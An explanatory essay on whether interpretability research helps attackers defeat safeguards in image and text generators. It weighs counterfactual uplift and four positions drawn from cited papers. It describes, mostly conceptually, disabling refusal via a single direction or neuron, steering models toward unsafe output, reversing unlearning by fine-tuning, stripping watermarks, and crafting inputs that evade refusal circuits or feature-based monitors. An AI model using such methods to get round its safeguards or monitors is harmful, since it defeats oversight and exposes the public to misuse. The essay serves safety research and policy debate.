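# Does interpretability research help attackers defeat the safeguards of image and text generators?

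## Safeguards, access and the tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an AI model by examining its internal computation. These models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the model has learned after it is trained.

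Much interpretability research is meant to make models safer. A researcher who can find the part of an image generator that carries a concept, or the part of a chatbot that makes it decline a harmful request, can inspect that part or monitor it while the model runs. In principle, the researcher could also switch it off. Barez and colleagues call the techniques "inherently dual-use", and the worry has some force for image and text generators because people already try to strip the hidden marks from AI-made pictures, get past filters and refusals, and bring back content that a developer has removed from a model. Whether interpretability helps them depends a good deal on where each safeguard sits and how much of the system they can access.

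### How the generators produce images and text

Many text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *What the DAAM* (2022), an interpretability paper on the image generator Stable Diffusion, lists three parts of the system. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A denoising network removes the noise, guided by those vectors, and an image decoder turns the result into pixels.

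The denoising network in such a system works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. The decoder expands the latent at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this arrangement to make training cheaper, because training a powerful pixel-based model often took hundreds of GPU days.

During training, developers compress a captioned image, add a known amount of noise and have the network predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise to remove, guided by the prompt at each step. In Stable Diffusion, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains, the vectors for the prompt enter through the cross-attention layers, which use them to update the partly formed image. The finished image is a sample from a distribution, written $p(x \mid c)$ in *The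 Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes how likely the model is to produce each image $x$ given the text $c$. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. To remove a concept, a developer must therefore change the whole distribution, because there is no stored picture to delete.

Newer generators keep this overall structure but change its components. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net, an older type of denoising network, with a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Text encoders have also grown. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) contrasts the original Stable Diffusion's encoder, which accepted only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a later one that has 4.7 billion parameters. Findings about where the older design represents concepts may therefore not apply to the newer one.

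A language model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Inside the transformer, each token has a vector that passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some detail, Barez and colleagues write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

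The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the information at one position, and often retrieves facts. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can examine each component's contribution separately. This is one reason interpretability has advanced furthest on language models. Barez and colleagues judge that mechanistic understanding of diffusion models is still lacking, so evidence about image generators rests on less understanding of how the models work.

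### Four safeguards and where they sit

Refusal is a model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests. Developers produce it largely by having people rate the model's answers and training the model towards the highly rated ones. They also devise their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The resulting behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and general knowledge, rather than in a readable list of banned topics.

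Concept erasure edits the weights of a generator so it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as an artist's style or a particular person's face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this unlearning and gives the example of photorealistic images of nude bodies. Developers erase a concept after the model has learned it, whereas they filter training data to try to keep the model from learning it in the first place.

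A content filter is separate from the model and blocks prompts, outputs or both. It does not change the model, which could still produce the blocked material if the filter let the request through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated content that a matching detector can recognise. In an image, it is a faint pattern across the pixels, and in text, it is a slight bias in the choice of words. A watermark helps people trace where content came from, but it doesn't prevent anyone from generating it.

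A watermark can be added after an image is generated or during generation. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google has put on more than ten billion images and video frames. It is post-hoc, meaning that a separate network adds it after the generator has finished. Google chose this design because one watermark can serve all its current and future generators, and engineers can update it without changing any of them. The drawback is that it always alters the image slightly. Watermarks added during generation, in some schemes by the generator's own weights, can be lossless, but Gowal and colleagues note that they may make the generator's output less varied and that each is tied to one model. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker, because anyone who runs a copy of the generator without the separate watermarking program gets images without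 the post-hoc watermark.

### Reading and changing what happens inside

Activations are the numbers a layer of the network produces while processing one input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. Barez and colleagues imagine a single unit, or neuron, whose activation is high whenever the text contains the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. A researcher could turn this neuron up or down to push the output towards or away from blue things. Most real neurons are harder to interpret, because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

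For this reason researchers tend to look for directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a patient tells a medical chatbot about passing out at home for a few seconds, and the chatbot recommends going to hospital. The patient objects that it was probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees. Suppose a researcher records the activations from many texts in which an assistant gives in like this, and from many in which it stands by its advice. The difference between the two averages is a direction, $v$, that runs from giving in to holding firm. The product $v^\top h$ then measures how far a new set of activations $h$ lies along it. This method assumes that the model represents the behaviour in a roughly linear way, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known exceptions.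 They also warn, using refusal as an example, that a direction that works may not capture everything the model uses.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for the chatbot, a researcher would label a few hundred conversations by whether the chatbot gave in, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because activations also contain information that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can even score well by fitting noise. One check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Knowing that the information is present may be enough for a defender who only wants to monitor the chatbot, but someone who wants to change its behaviour needs to know what causes it.

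Probes and averaged directions both require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands, and many of the features match recognisable concepts. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

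where $z$ holds the strengths of the features and $D$ rebuilds the activations from them. The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Applied to the chatbot, an SAE might break one dense vector into a handful of features for fainting, hospitals and agreement with the user. The labels are easy to over-read. A feature can have a tidy human description and still play no part in what the model goes on to do.

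Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In the simplest form, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. With the direction from the chatbot example and a positive $\alpha$, the chatbot becomes more likely to repeat that the patient should go to hospital. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Steering also serves as a test, because if adding a direction changes the behaviour as predicted, the direction probably has something to do with the cause. However, a vector derived from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. Steering can also be used for harm, since a negative $\alpha$ would make the same chatbot give in more readily.

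### What an attacker can reach

All these tools require white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. The companies that run the leading commercial models keep that access to themselves. Anyone can get it for an open-weight model by downloading the weights.

The weakest attacker has only an output, such as a picture saved from social media. Refusals and filters worked or failed before the picture existed, so the watermark is the only safeguard left to attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the same international review, that fairly simple processing of a file can remove or degrade watermarks. This requires no knowledge of the generator, so an attacker who has only the output can do it.

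An attacker who can send prompts to a service and see its outputs faces refusal, erasure and filters together, usually without knowing which of them blocked a given request. The provider can also watch for abuse and close the account. If the provider offers a public watermark detector, the attacker can test altered images against it, so Gowal and colleagues mention limits on how often anyone may query the detector. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such fine-tuning can override safeguards even though the weights never leave the company.

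An attacker who has the weights can run a private copy of the model. This copy lacks the original service's filters and any watermark added by a separate program, unless the attacker chooses to install them. The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and further training or editing can undo much of that protection. The developer also cannot recall the model once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues regard filtering the training data as one of the most durable defences in this setting, because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired.

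| Safeguard | Holds only an output | Can query a service | Has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (in the weights) | Out of reach | Can try other prompts | Can retrain, edit or steer the model |
| Concept erasure (an edit to the weights) | Out of reach | Can try other prompts | Can retrain, edit or steer the model |
| Content filter (around the model) | Out of reach | Can try to get requests or outputs past it | Can run the model without it |
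| Watermark added after generation | Can alter the file | Can alter the file, and test it if a detector is public | Can run the model without it |
| Watermark written by the weights | Can alter the file | Can alter the file, and test it if a detector is public | Can also change the weights that write it |

Only the last column leaves room for interpretability in the direct sense, but the columns are less separate in practice than on paper. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and they stress how these groups interact. One capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. This already happens with image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most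 common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

An attacker who can only query a commercial service could also study an open model and hope that the closed one works the same way inside. How well this would work depends on how similar separately trained models are. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns, but less for the stronger idea that their internal representations converge. A detailed finding about one model may therefore be little help in attacking another.

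### Counterfactual uplift

Suppose a paper shows that an attacker with the weights can use a model's internals to remove a safeguard. That establishes that the attack works. It does not establish that interpretability made the attacker any more dangerous, because the same person might have managed as well without it. The quantity of interest is counterfactual uplift: what a method adds beyond the best alternative open to the same attacker at the same cost. As a rough formula,

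$$\text{uplift} = S_{\text{internals}}(a, c) - \max_{r} S_r(a, c)$$

where $S$ is the rate of success, $a$ the attacker, $c$ the cost, and $r$ ranges over the routes that need no interpretability. To take invented numbers, let an attack on a model's internals succeed 90 per cent of the time. If ordinary fine-tuning at the same cost succeeds 88 per cent of the time, the uplift is two points. If the best alternative manages only 30 per cent, it is sixty.

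The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued that the case against releasing a model should rest on the risk it adds to what already exists. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the analysis: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns marginal risk into a calculation. A developer estimates how much harm would occur without the AI assistant, based on how long it would take to cause harm and how willing novices would be to spend that time. The developer then estimates the harm with the assistant and its safeguards in place,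 and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

Those works compare a world that has a certain model with a world that lacks it. For interpretability the comparison is narrower. The attacker has the same model and the same access in both cases, and only knowledge of the internals differs. This is a demanding baseline, because attackers already have other effective methods. Those with the weights can fine-tune the model, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning. Prompting is available even to attackers who can only query the model. In figures that developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attacks through the input alone still succeeded about half the time within ten attempts.

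The definition of uplift should include the resources and skill an attack requires, because a method can also provide uplift by reducing either one for an existing attack. Interpretability methods vary widely in the resources they need. A steering vector needs little more than a set of contrasting examples, while one elaborate relative of the SAE can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a language model of nine billion parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. An attacker with that much computing power has many other options, and the comparison has to include them.

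A method's uplift can also change when the method itself does not. If developers find a way to make models resist fine-tuning, the best alternative gets worse, and a technique that added nothing last year may begin to matter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that defences adapt as risks appear, so a measurement against today's defences can go out of date. A more immediate problem is that few such measurements exist. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools. Similarly, if an interpretability paper reports a success rate without a fine-tuning or prompting result for comparison, the uplift remains unknown.

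## Four positions on whether interpretability helps attackers

Few studies measure how much interpretability research helps attackers, so people argue about its dual use mostly from assumptions. Much of this argument appears in the short ethics or broader-impact statements at the end of many machine-learning papers, where researchers judge the risks of their own work. These researchers know the methods well, but they seldom include measurements, and they had already decided to publish when they wrote the statements.

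Some people think interpretability helps attackers, some think it adds little to what attackers can already do, some think it helps defenders more than attackers, and others think the tools are too weak to help either side much. One person can hold several of these views, since the answer may differ between a closed service and a model whose weights anyone can download. The survey by Barez and colleagues contains material that supports three of them.

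### Interpretability tells attackers where to aim

On this view, localization helps attackers by shortening their search. A generator can have billions of weights, and an attacker who wants to disable a safeguard without ruining everything else must find the part that matters. *SAEmnesia* (2025), a tool built for defence, gives some idea of how much shorter the search could be. It erases concepts from an image generator with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained so that each concept gets a single feature. With an ordinary SAE, tuning the erasure of one concept took 210 trials, covering 30 combinations of features at 7 strengths each. With one feature per concept, it takes 7 trials. An attacker with an equally good map of a safeguard could expect a similar reduction.

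Knowing where a model represents a concept also helps anyone who wants to amplify it. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used an SAE to block unwanted content in image generators, and they warn in their impact statement that people could misuse the method to promote such content. Barez and colleagues make the same point about knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts in a language model's weights and can insert a falsehood as easily as it can correct an error.

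The overlap between attack and defence is clearest in safety audits, because an auditor who finds that a model is vulnerable has already carried out the attack. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could make eight open-weight language models behave unsafely, and it worked on most of them. They recommend steering as a tool for systematic audits, but also write that it serves "adversaries or auditors" and call for better defences inside the models.

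All these cases require the attacker to change the model, but Barez and colleagues also describe two in which the attacker changes only the input. If researchers publish an analysis of the circuit behind a model's refusals (the group of components that together produce them), an attacker with access to the model could write dangerous requests that do not activate the circuit. If a company monitors its model by watching certain SAE features and the list of features becomes public, attackers could evade the monitor with inputs that leave those features inactive.

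Other researchers raise the same concern about different systems. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) studies language models that look for security holes in code. It identifies a mechanism that responds to signs of safe or unsafe code, and calls this "a concrete attack surface" because someone could write vulnerable code that avoids the patterns the model has learned. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads. Someone who knows which circuits drive a behaviour could disrupt it more precisely.

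These input-based cases are the most troubling part of the argument, because attackers can use an input in more places than an edit. A prompt developed on an open-weight model may also work on a closed service that runs a closely related model.

The remaining premises concern what happens after someone finds a weakness. An attacker needs only one route to a harmful output, so a defender has to protect them all. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It treats publishing attack findings as especially risky when the attacks transfer between models, scale up easily or work on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. Interpretability findings about refusal in open models often meet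 the last condition.

Barez and colleagues classify attackers' use of interpretability as a current risk, but their examples are mostly hypothetical. They explain how published knowledge could help an attacker, without comparing that attacker with one who never read the research.

### It adds little to what attackers already have

Researchers who publish attacks on refusal usually accept that their methods work but deny that they make much difference. An outsider who can edit a model's activations normally has its weights, and can therefore use known methods to fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

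In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) show that changing a single neuron can switch off refusals in open-weight language models. In their broader impacts statement, they acknowledge that someone could misuse the method, but they do not believe the work substantially alters the risk, because misuse requires white-box access and fine-tuning already jailbreaks such models.

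The reasoning goes back at least to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who used one direction in activation space to disable refusal in a range of open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They concede that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking, but judge that it does not much change the risk of releasing model weights. They also argue for publishing on the grounds that, although misuse of the models of 2024 may have posed little danger, that could change quickly as models improved, and policymakers would need to know how fragile the safeguards were. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), a later paper on suppressing refusal, similarly concludes that the need for full white-box access limits the practical danger and that the scientific insight outweighs the remaining risk.

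This argument has a strength that is easy to miss, which is that it does not depend on how good interpretability becomes. No attack can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so the best route that needs no interpretability puts a ceiling on uplift. In the notation of the earlier formula,

$$\text{uplift}(a, c) \le 1 - \max_r S_r(a, c)$$

If fine-tuning already works 95 per cent of the time for some attacker and budget (an invented figure), no discovery about the model's internals can raise the success rate by more than five percentage points.

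Sharing modified models further weakens the case for worry. People who download a model with its refusals already removed hardly care whether the removal cost five dollars or five hundred. A cheaper method helps only the person who removes the refusals, and for a popular model one such person may be enough.

Attackers without the weights may not need to look inside a model either. *MarkNull* (2026) removes watermarks from AI-generated images without information about the watermark or access to its detector, so an attacker who can use it has little reason to study how a generator adds its watermark.

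This argument is weakest on cost, because the bound above holds for one attacker at one budget and is tight only where the alternatives already work well. Arditi and colleagues report that they can jailbreak a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing, using a method that is simpler than earlier fine-tuning and needs less data. This is a convenience for a professional team, but fine-tuning might have failed for somebody with little skill and no budget, and in that case the bound allows a large uplift. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* proposes asking whether a publication merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The word "marginally" in the ethics statements matters a great deal under that test, but the statements include no measurement to support it.

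The argument addresses the worry about people who edit models, but it applies less well to an attacker who uses knowledge of a circuit or a monitor to write a better prompt. The natural comparison for that attack is ordinary prompting, and fine-tuning is irrelevant if the target is a closed service.

### It helps defenders more

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that interpretability plausibly helps defenders more than attackers. A technology can be useful to both sides and still favour one of them. In the post's examples, more research into walls probably benefits defenders, while more research into what viruses can do benefits attackers. The post also draws on biosecurity, where people have thought longer about such trade-offs.

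One reason to agree is that a company has white-box access to every model it builds, including the ones it never releases, months before anyone else can send the model a prompt. If researchers discover a general method for finding weak safeguards, the developers of closed models can run it first, and outside attackers cannot run it on those models at all.

Defenders can also use attackers' techniques. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one to repair a safety method for image generators. The method guides a diffusion model away from harmful content described in a text prompt. It works poorly on a model from which a developer has already erased the harmful concept, presumably because the words in the safety prompt no longer point to the concept, even though the model can still produce the content. The paper uses Concept Inversion,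 which earlier researchers had used to recover erased concepts, to find the model's remaining internal representation of the concept. With that representation in place of the prompt, the guidance method can suppress the content again. The paper acknowledges that Concept Inversion could still be misused. Kazemi and colleagues similarly found that the neuron they switched off to attack a model could, if left on, serve as a detector of harmful prompts.

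The other main premise is the value of open research. After describing how attackers might exploit interpretability, Barez and colleagues add a note arguing that dual use is a problem for responsible deployment and evaluation, and does not justify restricting interpretability research itself. They write that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that open research lets outsiders scrutinise the work, replicate it and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. However, they ask researchers to weigh the harm of publishing particular details.

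Barez and colleagues' claim is also weaker than the heading above, because they say that both sides gain but not which side gains more. Their position on restriction could hold even if attackers gained slightly more from interpretability, as long as secrecy would harm defenders even more. *Dissecting the Black Box* goes further. It weighs the risk that attackers will evade a vulnerability detector against the value of being able to check why the detector flagged a piece of code, and favours transparency for security-critical uses. To address the risk of evasion, it recommends testing production systems with attacks based on the circuits it found.

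The same thinking appears in research on watermarks. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes an attack on one class of defences and a provably secure replacement. Its ethics section argues that the public and developers are best served if researchers expose the limits of a defence before companies adopt it widely. This argument is persuasive when a paper presents a replacement along with the attack, as this one does, but papers that show how to bypass a model's refusals often call for stronger safeguards without providing any.

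This position is most open to challenge on repair, since scrutiny helps defenders if they can act on what it finds. A company can retrain or re-filter a hosted model within days, and every user gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can apply the lesson to the next release, but the weakness stays in every existing copy. Someone could therefore consistently believe that scrutiny favors defenders for closed services and attackers for models already in circulation.

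The workshop report expresses hope that the knowledge that helps attackers target a system will also enable defences, but notes that using interpretability to find weak points still takes very expert humans. It asks whether people who know a field of application, rather than the internals of neural networks, could do this with suitable tools. Until they can, many of the smaller organisations that deploy AI will be poorly placed to gain the defender's advantage.

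### The tools are too weak to help either side much

Both people who are hopeful about interpretability and people who fear it tend to assume that finding a concept inside a model gives control over it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) calls this the unstated premise of a common research routine. In that routine, researchers find where a network makes a decision, intervene there, and take the resulting change in behaviour as proof that they found the right place.

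The researchers tested the premise on a harmless behavior, the writing of plus and minus signs by language models in the middle of long calculations. A model will sometimes get one sign wrong and do everything after it correctly. The researchers applied the same localization method and intervention to five open-weight models. In all five, the sign was determined late in the network. In four, subtracting a single direction from the activations flipped the sign in a useful share of the errors. In the fifth, Phi-4, the location was just as clear, but the intervention did almost nothing because about fifteen layers wrote the sign redundantly and by a large margin. The researchers could not have predicted from the location alone which model the intervention would fail on.

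Signs in a calculation are very different from safeguards, and four successes out of five is a high rate. But if safeguards behave similarly, an attacker who learns where refusal is located in one model cannot assume that this knowledge will help defeat another model's safeguards. A defender who hopes to strengthen refusal at that location has the same problem.

Changing a model's behavior by editing a component is also weak evidence that the component stores the relevant concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attempts to make a language model more truthful by editing attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. It picks 24 heads at random and searches for the best edit to each one alone. For five of them, editing that single head works as well as editing a set of sixteen together. Researchers who had tried only one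 of these five might have concluded that the model stored the concept of truthfulness there, but there was no reason to think so, because a probe could not read truthfulness accurately from any of them.

Some of the scepticism about the best-known tools comes from people who built them. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) conclude that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good at detecting concepts in image generators but poor at controlling them. Some of these researchers had earlier created SAEmnesia, an SAE-based tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave lower priority to fundamental SAE research after simple probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report growing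 concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, and propose judging it by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

Even a careful explanation may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both had missed something. Those networks performed a precisely defined mathematical task, but nobody has a comparable definition of what a chatbot does when it refuses.

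An older version of this position appears in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum essay. It argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The essay is about making AI safe, but the claim would apply equally to breaking safeguards, and in that form it fits with the argument from fine-tuning. One commenter objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. The essay's author later reported, in a comment there, being more optimistic about the field, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, which reads and steers high-level concepts through a model's activations. Smith and colleagues' result bears only on the SAE part of that optimism, and representation engineering matters more for attacks on refusal.

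Interpretability tools that are too weak to protect a model may still be strong enough to attack it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) describe steering as a "coarse behavioral knob" that flattens a rich internal structure, and consider it unsuitable as a principled safety mechanism. In the same statement, they warn that people could use similar techniques to suppress refusals. A defender needs a method that works on nearly every input, including those designed to defeat it, and that leaves the model useful to everyone else, whereas an attacker can discard failures and try again. Barez and colleagues add that interpretability tools can fail silently: a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error. This is a serious problem for a company relying on one as a safeguard, but not for an attacker, who can see at once that the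 model has refused.

The result on attention heads has a similar complication. If a model's behaviour can be controlled from many unrelated places, researchers are often wrong about where a concept sits, as the sceptics say. But an attacker who only wants to change the behaviour does not need the explanation to be right.

### Where the positions part

How much interpretability helps an attacker depends largely on whether the safeguard is localized. If refusal runs through a few components, identifying them helps an attacker, but it also shows a defender what to watch. This knowledge is much less useful if many layers do the same job, as they do when Phi-4 writes its signs. The answer may differ for refusal, an erased concept and a watermark, because developers put them into a system in different ways, and it may change as methods improve. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*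 (2026) proposes stricter tests before researchers assign a role to a component, so that safety audits rely on better-supported claims. It acknowledges that more precise localization could also help people target a model's weaknesses.

Even if interpretability research locates a safeguard perfectly, it might not help attackers who can defeat the safeguard without looking inside the model. People who fear the research and people who think it adds little disagree on this point. Resolving it requires comparing interpretability, given equal resources, with fine-tuning for attackers who have the weights, prompting for those who have only a service, and image processing for those who have only a picture. The ethics statements mostly compare access, pointing out that interpretability and fine-tuning both require the weights. That leaves out effort and skill, which a simpler method would reduce.

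Defenders may be able to use the same knowledge. For example, a direction that switches refusal off may also make a good detector. But the detector has to keep working after attackers learn of it, and a defender has to be running the model, which isn't the case when an attacker uses a private copy of an open-weight model. Good results on a standard test are therefore weak evidence about the balance between the two sides unless the test includes people trying to evade the detector.

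Finally, the case for withholding findings assumes that secrecy lasts. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* casts doubt on this by showing that attackers who can submit images to a detector in batches can reconstruct a transformation that its designers meant to keep secret. The evidence from research on refusal is less clear. Within about two years of the paper by Arditi and colleagues, several other groups had published related ways to suppress refusals. This could mean that the knowledge would have come out anyway, or that publication sped up the later work, since those groups had read the earlier paper. Kazemi and colleagues, for example, follow its choice of data and use its method as their baseline.

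## How far concepts can be located inside a generator

A safeguard confined to one small part of a model is easier to find, watch and remove than one spread throughout it. Most of the evidence on how localized concepts are comes from harmless examples, such as Van Gogh's style, the city where the Space Needle stands or the colour of a stop sign. Researchers use the same few methods to look for refusals and erased concepts, so it matters how well those methods work on these easier targets.

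### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much one component contributes to an output by comparing three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model an ordinary prompt and stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the words that name a concept, so the concept disappears from the output. The restored run keeps the noise but copies one component's activations from the clean run. If the concept reappears, that component was carrying information about it.

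Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as a fraction of what the noise destroyed:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{restored}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $S$ is a score for how strongly the concept appears in the output. Suppose a picture scores 0.80 for Van Gogh's style in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring one layer raises the score to 0.60. The layer has recovered 0.50 of the 0.70 that the noise removed, or 71 per cent. For a language model, $S$ can be the probability of the right word. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model completing a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when noise is added to the landmark's name.

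The scores of different layers need not add up to 100, so a score of 71 per cent does not mean that the layer stores 71 per cent of the concept. If one layer passes information to the next, restoring either may bring back most of the concept. Researchers also often restore several neighbouring layers at once (Hase and colleagues use five by default), in which case the score applies to the whole group.

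Tracing is one case of a more general procedure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, writes the effect of an internal quantity $o$ as

$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})$ means that the researcher overwrites $o$ with $\tilde{o}$. In patching, $\tilde{o}$ comes from a run on a different input, as in the restored run above. In ablation, it is zero or an average value. These can give different answers about the same component. Restoring a layer shows that the layer can bring the concept back, while ablating it shows whether the model can manage without it. A model with a backup route could pass the first test and show almost nothing on the second.

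The answer also depends on how the experiment is set up. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, reviews earlier warnings that results vary with the prompts, the kind of corruption, the size of the component and the score. It treats a patching result as evidence that a component contributes under one particular setup, not as a full account of what the model computes. *Weight Patching* (2026) raises a problem that matters more for editing a model. A component's activations can be important even though its own weights do not implement the capability, because the component may only be where signals computed elsewhere come together. Someone who edits that component's weights would then be changing the wrong parameters.

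### Contrast directions and sparse features

Tracing can point to a layer, but a layer's activations may still contain thousands of numbers. To find a concept among them, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a house in the style of Van Gogh and a house in the style of a painting. The contrast direction is the average difference between their activations:

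$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is the prompt with the concept and $x_i^{-}$ its partner without. Pairing removes most of what the scene itself contributes. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the house gave $(5, 2)$ with the style and $(2, 2)$ without it, while a boat gave $(6, 7)$ and $(3, 6)$. The differences are $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, so $v = (3, 0.5)$. The second number varies a lot between houses and boats but hardly at all with the style, and the average nearly ignores it. However, pairing cannot remove something that always accompanies the concept. If every styled prompt also mentioned a museum, the direction would be partly about museums.

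*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses a vector of this kind for defence. The vector is the difference between prompts that mention nudity and matching prompts that do not, and subtracting it gives a safe target for the edited model. The idea came from a published attack, which had used the same difference to represent nudity. The direction was useful to both attackers and defenders, and finding it took only a set of paired prompts.

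An SAE looks for many concepts at once, without pairs. Cassano and colleagues train theirs on the activations of an image generator, where $x$ is the vector for one small patch of the picture. The SAE computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(u), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ compares the patch with a long list of learned patterns, and ReLU sets every negative match to zero. TopK then keeps the $k$ strongest matches and zeroes the rest. This fixes the number of active features directly, where the standard version described earlier discourages activity with a penalty. The decoder rebuilds the patch from the survivors. If $d_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the rebuilt patch is

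$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{n \,:\, z_n > 0} z_n d_n$$

so every feature has its own direction $d_n$, and the patch is a short sum of them. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a small term that stops features from going permanently unused.

Nobody tells the SAE which feature means "horse", so the researcher has to match features to concepts afterwards. Cassano and colleagues use a score from SAeUron, the earlier SAE-based erasure tool. Leaving out a small constant, it is

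$$\text{score}(n, c) = \frac{\mu_n(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_n(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

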